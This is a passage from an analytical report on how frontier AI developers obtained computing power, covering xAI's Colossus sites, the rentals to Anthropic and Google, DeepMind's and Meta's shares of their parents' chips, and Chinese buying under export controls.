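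Gas turbines pollute the air, and local residents and environmental groups objected that xAI was running them without permits. The dispute was mainly about whether turbines that stay at a site for less than a year need a permit. Environmental groups counted as many as 35 turbines at Colossus 1 in spring 2025, and that July the county health department issued a permit for 15.

For its second data center, xAI put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests xAI may have done this to get faster approval. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, traces the lawsuits against the project to xAI's decision to supply its own power. The Decoder expects SpaceX's spending on turbines to cause more conflicts.

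The disputes did not stop either data center from opening. But xAI gained some of its speed by running turbines while people were still arguing over whether that was legal. Other developers may be unable or unwilling to do the same.

### Colossus 2

xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, in February 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for both sites.

| Date | Site | Capacity | Power for computing | Cost to date |
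|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100e | – | – |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 H100e | – | – |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 H100e | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 H100e | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | Colossus 1 | 276,000 H100e | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.11 million H100e | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
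| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.82 million H100e | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

The first block at Colossus 2 was about 110,000 GB200s, and the second was 110,000 GB300s. SpaceX then added at least 220,000 more GB300s by June 2026.

SpaceX says the first block took 91 days to build, but that probably covers only the last part of the work. Epoch AI found from satellite images that the turbines weren't fully connected in early September 2025, more than six months after land clearing began. Even so, construction was very fast for a site of this size.

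Musk has also announced capacity before it existed. In early 2026 he said Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The prospectus reports 1.0 GW for the two sites together at the end of March, but specifies that this is the rated power of the installed chips, not the power they draw. Epoch AI's estimates for early April add up to about 830 MW.

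Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 was still at about 946 megawatts in November, making it the second-largest AI data center. About 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so the site's capacity could well have been above 1,000 megawatts or as low as 700.

### What the speed did for Grok

Colossus 1 let a company less than two years old train a model about as large as OpenAI's. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000 H100e started running. It hasn't published the exact training compute, but a three-month run on that cluster, at 25% of the chips' peak speed, would come to

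100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is within the range that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month. xAI used the enlarged cluster for Grok 4, which followed in July, and reported that the model's reinforcement learning took about as much compute as its pretraining.

When Grok 3 came out, it reached first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it about a month later. Grok 4 led the combined benchmark index of the testing company Artificial Analysis when it came out, and GPT-5 followed a month later.

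SpaceX says that Grok matched the leading models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, within two years of its first release, and that other developers took longer. This is only one benchmark, and xAI started later, so it could learn from methods other companies had already worked out. Even so, xAI could hardly have caught up this quickly without a large cluster. If Colossus 1 had taken two years to build, it would have opened in May 2026, long after Grok 4 came out.

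xAI has not kept the position it had in 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the developers most likely to dominate the market, with Google DeepMind and Meta as possible challengers, and discussed xAI only for its computing power. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 that month. It has since released Grok 4.6, in August, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and Grok 4.7, in September, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

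The gap in revenue is wider. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $4.7 billion at Anthropic, and the SpaceX figure includes advertising on the social network X. About 117 million people a month used Grok's features, but only 1.9 million paid for a Grok subscription.

xAI had less computing power in total than the other leading American developers at the end of 2025, about 615,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. It had the largest single site for a while, but not the most research compute. The Grok models are therefore good evidence that a new company can buy its way to the frontier quickly, and weaker evidence about whether having the most chips keeps it there.

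### Did xAI use all its chips?

Neither xAI nor SpaceX has published how much the chips were used. The gigawatt figure in the prospectus and Epoch AI's estimates both measure the sites' capacity, so they would be just as high if the chips were idle.

The best clue is the prospectus, which describes the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure," as quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. This could mean that chips had been idle for months, or only that Colossus 1 had become free, since SpaceX was moving its training from there to Colossus 2 at the time.

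The size of the deal is more informative. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 and roughly 100,000 chips at Colossus 2, about 530,000 H100e in total, which is almost two-thirds of what the two sites held in April. A company would be unlikely to rent that many chips to a competitor if its own researchers badly needed them. SpaceX probably had more computing power than it could use well, even if few of the chips were completely idle.

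SpaceX was still expanding, so its own researchers may not have lost much computing power. Subtracting Anthropic's share from the June total leaves about 860,000 H100e, more than xAI had in December 2025. Google has since agreed to rent another 110,000 chips. If these are similar to the others at Colossus 2, about 580,000 H100e would remain, close to the December level, and the rentals would have taken up roughly all the growth of early 2026. SpaceX also shares the remaining capacity with Cursor, a coding software company it has agreed to merge with.

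### The rental to Anthropic

Anthropic announced the rental on May 6, 2026. According to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, with lower payments in May and June while SpaceX was still adding capacity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the payments through May 2029 would total nearly $45 billion. Either side could end the deal earlier on 90 days' notice.

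SpaceX wanted that exit. Musk wrote that the "short term was our request, not Anthropic's" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). When American securities regulators asked about the deal, SpaceX replied that it could easily find other customers or use the chips for its own models. The final prospectus in June added an initial three-month period during which neither side could give notice.

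Google's agreement works similarly, at $920 million a month. The two deals had a headline value of about $75 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the terms required the customers to pay at most about $9 billion.

Anthropic's original price works out to about $3.20 per H100e-hour for 530,000 H100e. That is well above the $2.35 an hour for a one-year H100 rental in March, which supports Epoch AI's suspicion that Anthropic was paying a large premium. Google's price is even higher, at about $11.50 per chip-hour by robonomics' estimate, or roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour if the chips are GB200s.

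Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged the deal. According to Anthropic's October prospectus, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. At the original price per H100e, that would pay for about 1.3 million H100e, almost all the capacity the two sites had in June. SpaceX can't have rented out that much of the June capacity while also supplying Google and training Grok, so Anthropic must be getting newly added capacity, paying more per H100e, or both.

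The rental has changed SpaceX's finances. Its AI business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, SpaceX made its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to the AI business. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for about $5.03 billion of revenue that quarter. Anthropic spent about the same amount on short-term compute in that period, so nearly all of that spending probably went to SpaceX.

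### A mistake or a good investment?

The rental may mean that xAI bought far more computing power than it had a use for. It built Colossus to train leading models and sell them, but by early 2026 its models were bringing in little revenue. A company with better models or more customers would have kept the chips.

The other interpretation is that power, sites and chips became so scarce that owning them was valuable in itself. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) takes this view and argues that this scarcity gives SpaceX pricing power and a higher valuation.

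How good the investment was depends on its cost. An earlier draft of the prospectus gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two blocks at Colossus 2. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* concludes from this that Anthropic's rent would repay SpaceX's capital spending in less than a month. But the $2.7 million figure can't include the chips, because it implies a total of about $1.2 billion for the two blocks, while Epoch AI estimates $18.6 billion with computing equipment. SpaceX's accounts show $26.5 billion of AI capital spending from 2023 through March 2026.

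Using Epoch AI's cost figures, the capacity that Anthropic first rented cost about $21 billion, which Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month would cover in about 17 months. That excludes running costs such as electricity and staff, but the return would still be very good if Anthropic keeps renting.

SpaceX was also lucky with the timing. At the October 2025 low of $1.70 per H100e-hour, the same capacity would have earned about $660 million a month and taken 32 months to pay off. xAI could not have known in 2024 that prices would recover just as Anthropic ran short of computing power.

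Building quickly mattered less for the rental than for Grok. Even if Colossus 1 had taken the usual two years to build, SpaceX would have had the chips in time to profit from renting them to Anthropic in May 2026. Speed mattered more for Colossus 2, because a two-year project that began in February 2025 would have missed the whole shortage of 2026.

The evidence favors the second reading for SpaceX's investors and the first for xAI's original plan. The early purchase put xAI near the top of the rankings for a few months, and then gave it a profitable business renting computing power to a competitor.

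That business could shrink quickly. Under the October terms, either side can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March. Anthropic plans to move to cheaper long-term capacity and could have left both by the end of May. SpaceX would then have to find new customers for most of its chips while still paying for the next expansion of Colossus 2.

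## Google DeepMind and Meta: drawing on a parent company's chips

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) get computing power from their parent companies, which buy chips all year round for several businesses at once and give each lab a share of the chips in operation. A lab that needs more can ask its parent to reassign chips that are already installed, instead of signing a contract and waiting for someone to build a data center.

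Other parts of the parent company want the same chips. DeepMind competes with search, advertising and Google's cloud customers, including Anthropic. MSL competes mainly with recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. How soon a lab gets computing power therefore depends on how fast its parent buys it and how the parent divides what it has.

Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company, and Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025. Even so, both companies were behind OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. Google has since caught up or nearly caught up, but Meta hasn't.

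### How a lab's share grows

Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 960,000 H100e running at the end of 2024 and 3.42 million a year later. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, it added about 11% a month, or roughly 340,000 H100e in December 2025 alone. With its estimated share unchanged at 46%, DeepMind would have received almost 160,000 of those, compared with the 100,000 in xAI's first cluster.

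If DeepMind had instead persuaded Google to raise its share by five percentage points, it would have gained about 170,000 H100e, only slightly more than it got from one month of Google's purchases. Unless DeepMind's share changed a lot during the year, its researchers gained much more from Google's purchases than from internal bargaining.

This arrangement also protects the lab from the risk that worried Amodei, because DeepMind doesn't owe anyone five years of payments. If Gemini, its family of AI models, sells badly, Google can rent out the spare chips, as SpaceX did with Colossus, and it already has a large cloud business for this.

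But when rental prices are high, Google gives up a lot of income by letting researchers use its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips cost it less than $1 per H100e-hour. If DeepMind used 100,000 H100e for three months of experiments, the direct cost would be at most about $220 million. At March 2026 H100 rental prices, a customer would have paid around $500 million for the same computing power.

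A rich parent company can also run short of chips. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026, apparently because its own supply didn't meet its needs. Its parent, Alphabet, planned to spend up to $205 billion on AI in 2026, according to *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The plan alarmed investors, and in October Alphabet's market value fell by almost $500 billion in one day.

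### How much of Google's compute DeepMind gets

Google doesn't publish DeepMind's share of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates it. Epoch starts with all the chips Google owns, subtracts those that aren't running yet, and estimates how much of the rest goes to developing and running DeepMind's models. The figures are for the end of 2025.

| Step | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips Google owned | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95–1.58 million |
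| TPUs Google owned | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07–4.55 million |
| All chips owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Share in operation | 69% | 55–88% |
| Operating fleet | 3.42 million H100e | 2.62–4.55 million |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% |
| DeepMind's share of the internal half | 57% | 40–81% |
| DeepMind's share overall | 46% | 32–67% |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |

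TPUs make up about three-quarters of Google's fleet. SemiAnalysis estimates that the seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar peak speed. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. A dollar of DeepMind's research budget therefore probably buys more than twice as much computation as a dollar OpenAI spends on rented Nvidia chips.

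The two halves in the table come from Anat Ashkenazi, Google's finance chief. Epoch AI reports that she expected about half of Google's AI computing capacity to go to the cloud business in 2025, and that the company forecast slightly more than half for 2026. It isn't clear whether Google measures this in power, money or computation.

Some of the cloud half still counts toward DeepMind, because businesses that pay to use Gemini usually do so through Google Cloud. Epoch AI thinks this took less than a million H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic both sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and Anthropic probably used less than a million H100e to serve all its customers. The overall share is then

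0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%.

The 57% is the least certain figure, but Google's accounts provide some support for it. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion in expenses for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly for shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year. If half of Alphabet's $16.8 billion paid for compute at slightly less than $1 per H100e-hour, it would have covered about a million H100e. Epoch AI thinks that estimate might be too high, since nobody outside Google knows how much of the money went to salaries.

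SemiAnalysis put the figure higher, at about 40% of all Google's computing capacity for DeepMind's training alone. This is hard to reconcile with an even split between cloud and internal uses, because it would leave 10% for consumer versions of Gemini, search, advertising, maps and everything else Google does, which seems far too little. Either one of the figures is wrong or they measure different things.

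Estimates of DeepMind's computing power range from less than Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100e to almost 50% more than OpenAI's 1.74 million. Google owned nearly three times as much computing power as OpenAI used, but these estimates don't show whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more.

DeepMind's growth is even harder to measure. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the end of 2024 is 420,000 H100e, which would mean almost fourfold growth in 2025. But Epoch AI had no direct evidence of how Google divided its computing power in 2024, so it assumed DeepMind's share was similar to its later share and widened the range. The estimate therefore can't show whether Google gave DeepMind a larger or smaller share as competition increased.

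### Gemini's recovery in late 2026

DeepMind's models went from behind the frontier to the top of a major ranking within a few months. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model does long programming tasks largely by itself. Google apparently had to scrap and rebuild the base model for Gemini 3.5 Pro because it did badly at coding, according to *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026) by the forecasting company FutureSearch. In August, FutureSearch put Google about 12 months behind the frontier and expected Gemini 4 in June 2027.

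Gemini 4 came much sooner. Google started pretraining it in late July, with its largest compute budget to date, and released the first version, Argon, on October 13. Argon entered the Artificial Analysis ranking in ninth place. On October 28 a second version, Carbon, took first place, though Google had restricted who could use it. A third, Neon, followed on November 18 and tied with OpenAI's newest model for second, three points behind Anthropic's best.

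FutureSearch had expected a long wait partly because pretraining a frontier model usually takes a hundred days or more, and post-training takes months after that. Argon came out about 11 weeks after pretraining began, which may be partly due to a larger fleet of chips. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for training GPT-4.5 is 100,000 H100s running for 165 days. If DeepMind used 500,000 H100e, about a third of what it had at the end of 2025, a run of that size would take 33 days at the same efficiency.

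Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in October that Argon had scored above the trend on Google's internal index of AI capabilities, and that Google credited this to more compute and organizational investment. This is unusually direct evidence, since developers rarely say why a model beat expectations. But Google gave the two causes together, so it's unclear how much the extra chips contributed. Google had also rebuilt a failed base model and changed the lab's leadership in the preceding months.

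Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt, a capability index had been rising at a steady rate. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over DeepMind in August, gave a different account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term to mean AI systems helping researchers design, train, debug and improve the next generation. He added that Google would never give up human oversight entirely, 财联社 reports.

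The two statements could both be true. The report came out with Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the three versions that followed over the next few weeks. AI can also help a lot with particular tasks, such as finding bugs, without making research as a whole much faster. Fast releases are weak evidence of fast research, because the four versions probably share a lot of their training and Google tuned them for different uses, such as speed or deeper research.

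The two statements also served different purposes. The report was about safety, and a finding that AI was rapidly accelerating AI research would have raised new risks for Google to deal with. Kavukcuoglu was trying to convince customers and investors that Google was back at the frontier. Google based its October finding on measurements, so it deserves more weight than a general remark in an interview, at least for the period up to Argon.

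A larger effect at Google would not have been surprising, because outside evaluators had just found one at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the finding and adds that AI probably caused most of the increase. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

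If both assessments are right, Anthropic got more help from AI than Google did, even though Google owns far more chips. One possible reason is that Google's models were worse at coding for much of the year, so they were less useful to its own researchers.

Several of Google's best-known researchers also left in the months before Gemini 4 came out. In August, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stopped running the lab and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and two other senior researchers left to start a company. Gemini 4 did well anyway, but its pretraining had started before the August reorganization, so the people who left may have helped design it.

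FutureSearch doubted from the start that the departures would do much harm. It cited an analysis by Mike Frantzen of 157 model releases and 171 personnel moves, in which labs that lost more senior people went on to build better models than similar labs. Competitors mostly recruit from labs that are already doing well, so this doesn't mean that losing people helps. Frantzen concluded that a lab's lasting advantage is its training software and hundreds of less famous staff.

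### Meta's clusters and Llama 4

Meta had a lot of computing power for frontier AI before most of its competitors did. In 2024 it announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each. That year it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The training run was one of the largest known at the time.

In late 2024 Meta finished a much bigger cluster, with 100,000 H100s, and used it for Llama 4. The cluster held roughly 15% of Meta's AI computing power and came a few months after xAI's first cluster of the same size.

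Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and the results were disappointing. An experimental version of one, tuned for conversation, came second on Chatbot Arena, but the downloadable version ranked far lower, and many developers felt misled. Meta had trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s, but never released it.

Behemoth was the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, and it used less than a third of the new cluster. Meta could have been using the other chips for experiments, but the cluster's headline size was still a poor guide to the size of the model Meta would train on it.

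Meta had roughly as much computing power as xAI and Anthropic, so a shortage of chips is not a convincing explanation for Llama 4's problems. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 248,000 H100e for frontier AI at the end of 2024, excluding those used for recommender systems, compared with about 203,000 for xAI and 209,000 for Anthropic. The estimate for Meta ranges from 124,000 to 480,000, so it may have had somewhat less than the other two. Still, both got better results than Meta. xAI's Grok 3 reached first place on Chatbot Arena in February 2025, and many programmers preferred Anthropic's models.

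### The promise of compute per researcher

Meta responded in 2025 by hiring top researchers away from competitors with very large pay packages and spending $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Wang now leads MSL's core team for language models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher."

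The second part of the promise is almost impossible to check. Epoch AI points out that it may exclude the computing power for full-sized training runs and for serving users, and that nobody outside Meta knows whom the company counts as a researcher. A lab can also raise its compute per researcher by having fewer researchers. A lab with 300,000 H100e and 300 researchers has 1,000 H100e per researcher, the same as a lab with 3 million H100e and 3,000 researchers, but the second lab can use ten times as much compute in a training run of the same length.

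Epoch AI's estimate of MSL's total is a better test of the first part. Like the estimate for DeepMind, it is for the end of 2025 and uses much the same steps.

| Step | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All chips Meta owned | 2.31 million H100e | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Share in operation | 74% | 62–91% |
| Operating fleet | 1.72 million H100e | 1.31–2.29 million |
| MSL's share | 52% | 33–81% |
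| MSL's part of the fleet | 892,000 H100e | 0.53–1.52 million |
| Rented from cloud companies | 91,000 H100e | 0–279,000 |
| MSL's compute | 996,000 H100e | 0.61–1.64 million |

By the middle estimates, MSL had about four times as much computing power as Meta's frontier lab had a year earlier, but only 57% as much as OpenAI. MSL probably didn't have an industry-leading amount yet, although the ranges of the estimates overlap.

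In late 2025, Meta began adding cloud contracts to fill the gap, even though it already owned more chips than OpenAI rented.

| Supplier | Reported value | Length | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $20 billion (not officially confirmed) | unknown | $3.3 billion if six years |
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | through 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | six years | $1.6 billion |
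| Nebius | $3 billion | five years | $0.6 billion |

Together, the deals cost about $7–8 billion a year. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes, $7.5 billion would pay for about 640,000 H100e for a year, equal to almost two-thirds of MSL's total at the end of 2025. Most of the rented capacity had not arrived by then. Meta probably rented it because building more data centers of its own would have taken longer.

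Meta introduced its most capable models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October 2026, more than a year after Zuckerberg's promise. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 62 for Google's Neon and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Wonder's score excludes the Full version, which may do better.

### Why Meta's chips haven't produced a leading model

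Recommender systems take a large share of Meta's chips and support an advertising business with more than $200 billion a year in revenue. Meta gives AI recommendations much of the credit for people spending 5% more time on Facebook and 30% more on Instagram videos in a year. Epoch AI thinks better recommendations could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta. A chip that improves recommendations can start to pay for itself right away, while a chip used by MSL might lead to a good model later.

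The size of this share is uncertain. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business and not to generative AI, but recommender systems could still have received less than a third of the AI spending. Suppose 51% of all spending went to the core business and 70% was for AI. The 30% that wasn't for AI would count as core business, leaving 21% for recommender systems. Commentators guessed in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, and Epoch AI estimated about half, with a wide range.

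Even with half its parent's chips, MSL had about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, not much less than Anthropic's 1.19 million. The comparison is less certain for 2026, because Anthropic's spending on compute nearly tripled in the first three quarters and there is no similar figure for MSL. But Meta was behind before that growth began, so competition from recommender systems for chips can't fully explain why.

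Staff changes probably mattered more. Meta had a large cluster by the end of 2024 but rebuilt its research team in mid-2025, so the new researchers had to choose their methods, collect data and adapt the training software while competitors were improving theirs. If Frantzen is right that a lab's advantage lies in its software and its less famous staff, hiring famous researchers wouldn't have let Meta catch up quickly. DeepMind lost some of its most senior people in 2026 but kept most of the staff who knew how to train Gemini, and it recovered within months.

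Meta also seems to have chosen the wrong research priorities for Llama 4. In September 2024, OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Neither of the Llama 4 models Meta released seven months later was a reasoning model. Extra compute had become more useful in post-training than in pretraining, as it was for GPT-5, so a very large pretraining run like Behemoth's was a poor use of chips unless Meta could follow it with good post-training.

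Google also made a serious mistake with the base model for Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it could start again with a larger compute budget. A lab that can get more chips quickly can recover sooner from a failed training run, as long as it knows what to change. This may be one of the main advantages of using a parent company's chips.

In 2026, Meta was reportedly discussing leasing some of its capacity to Anthropic for two years, for about $10 billion. At the March 2026 rental price for H100s, that would rent around 240,000 H100e for that long, almost a quarter of MSL's compute at the end of 2025. Like SpaceX's rental of Colossus, the talks are some evidence that the company had chips its own researchers didn't badly need.

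## Chinese developers: buying under export controls

A Chinese developer with plenty of money may still be unable to buy the chips it wants, because the American government controls exports of the most advanced ones. The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. The government has changed the rules several times since, so the best time to buy depends on the next rule change as well as prices and budgets.

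### High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described its purchases in an interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). High-Flyer started with a single GPU, had 100 in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019, and then built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, or about $155 million at the time.

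High-Flyer's purchase turned out to be very well timed, but that was partly luck. The company probably wasn't preparing for export controls, which were still more than a year away. Liang said his main motive was curiosity, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that AI research would need a lot of compute. Acquaintances saw the chips as a quirky hobby, according to Fortune (2025).

The cluster was also cheap for its size. Nvidia's standard server held eight A100s with fast direct links between them and nine network cards. High-Flyer's engineers put plug-in A100s into ordinary servers with one network card each. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports that these servers reached 83% of the standard server's speed in basic calculations for 60% of the price. The network needed 122 switches instead of 1,320, which brought the whole cluster's cost down to about half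 that of one built from standard servers.

The disadvantage was slow communication between GPUs, which have to combine their results after every training step. The engineers wrote their own software for this. In a test, it moved 6.3–8.1 gigabytes a second between servers, compared with 1.6–4.8 for Nvidia's software. They had designed the cluster mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). When much larger language models arrived, the engineers added fast links between pairs of GPUs.

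In a test with a 16-billion-parameter language model, each training step was 7.4 times faster on 320 of the cluster's GPUs than on 40, close to the ideal of eight. On 640 GPUs it was only 12 times faster, short of the ideal 16. The cluster was therefore better suited to running many medium-sized experiments at once than to one enormous run. Scheduling software could pause any job and resume it later, which let the engineers keep 99% of the GPUs occupied.

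An A100 has slightly less than a third of an H100's peak speed, so the cluster was equal to about 3,200 H100e. That is much smaller than xAI's first cluster, which had 100,000. But over a year, the cluster could do roughly ten times as much calculation as the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

When High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023, the controls were already in force and Chinese cloud companies were short of GPUs. Liang said venture capitalists were also reluctant to fund research that wouldn't quickly lead to products. Because DeepSeek could use High-Flyer's chips, it could start experimenting without waiting for a supplier or an investor. But the chips alone don't explain V3, since a few other large Chinese technology companies also had more than 10,000 GPUs in 2023.

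### What DeepSeek-V3's training figures measure

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage and prices them at an assumed $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
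| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

On 2,048 chips, this would take about 57 days. The figure is plausible, though some people doubted that so little compute was enough. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and the amount of training text that V3 should have needed about 2.5 million chip-hours.

Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for V3, and V3 performed as well or better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Most of the difference in GPU-hours comes from the design of the models. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, in this case 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, also about 11 times as many. The two companies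 trained on similar amounts of text.

The $5.6 million is the rental value of the final run and, according to the DeepSeek report, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of training the DeepSeek R1-series model that V3 learned reasoning from. If V3's final run took 10% to 23% of research compute spending, as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research compute behind it would have cost about $25–58 million. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek hasn't published the total.

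DeepSeek has more chips than those 2,048. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and was hiding them because they violated the export controls. According to ThePrint, he gave no evidence. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek had at least 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but that generation includes versions Nvidia could legally sell in China.

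If the guess that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips is right, V3's final training run used only about 4% of them, leaving many for experiments. Even then, DeepSeek had at most about an eighth of the 386,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

### How the controls changed buying

Export controls make it much riskier to buy in steps. In the earlier three-year example, a developer that makes three equal yearly purchases gets 2.4 capacity-years. If a ban takes effect after the first purchase and the developer can't buy anything comparable, it has only a third of a unit for three years, or 1.0 capacity-year. A developer that buys everything at the start gets 3.0 with or without the ban. A Chinese developer that expects tighter rules therefore has a good reason to stockpile, even if better chips are coming.

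The H800 shows how long a stockpile can last. It has the same peak speed as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which made it legal to sell in China until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek released V3, which was trained on H800s, more than a year later. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists two more models trained on H800s, both from 2025: Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, on 2,016 chips, and MiniMax-M1, on 512. Chinese companies probably bought most of these chips while sales were still legal, although some could have been smuggled.

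A cloud company can stockpile chips instead of the AI developer. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies, so one of them may have taken the risk of buying early.

After the H800, Nvidia sold China the H20, which has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed. In April 2025, the United States restricted the H20 too. Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reports that in July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Washington had lifted the restriction and shipments would begin soon. Nvidia was also planning another chip for China, the B30. Buyers of such chips risk a change in the rules between order and delivery.

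Chinese chips avoid some of this risk. Huawei makes one called Ascend, and Alibaba is using more of its own chips, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). But switching from Nvidia's chips takes work. In 2024, An and colleagues considered the software for the alternatives less mature. A Chinese company that designs its own chips may also depend on a foreign factory to make them.

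Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips abroad. They could use a data center in Malaysia or Indonesia over the internet without importing any chips.

Restricted chips have also reached China itself. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 GW of them ended up there. At about 900,000 H100e per gigawatt, that is roughly 1.35 million H100e. This is more than three-quarters of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, though many companies would have shared the chips.

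The public evidence for this is trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there, probably because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records only the first country it goes to. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But Nanos and colleagues found that servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000–450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. The trade data alone don't establish the 1.5 GW figure, which also relies on SemiAnalysis' private data.

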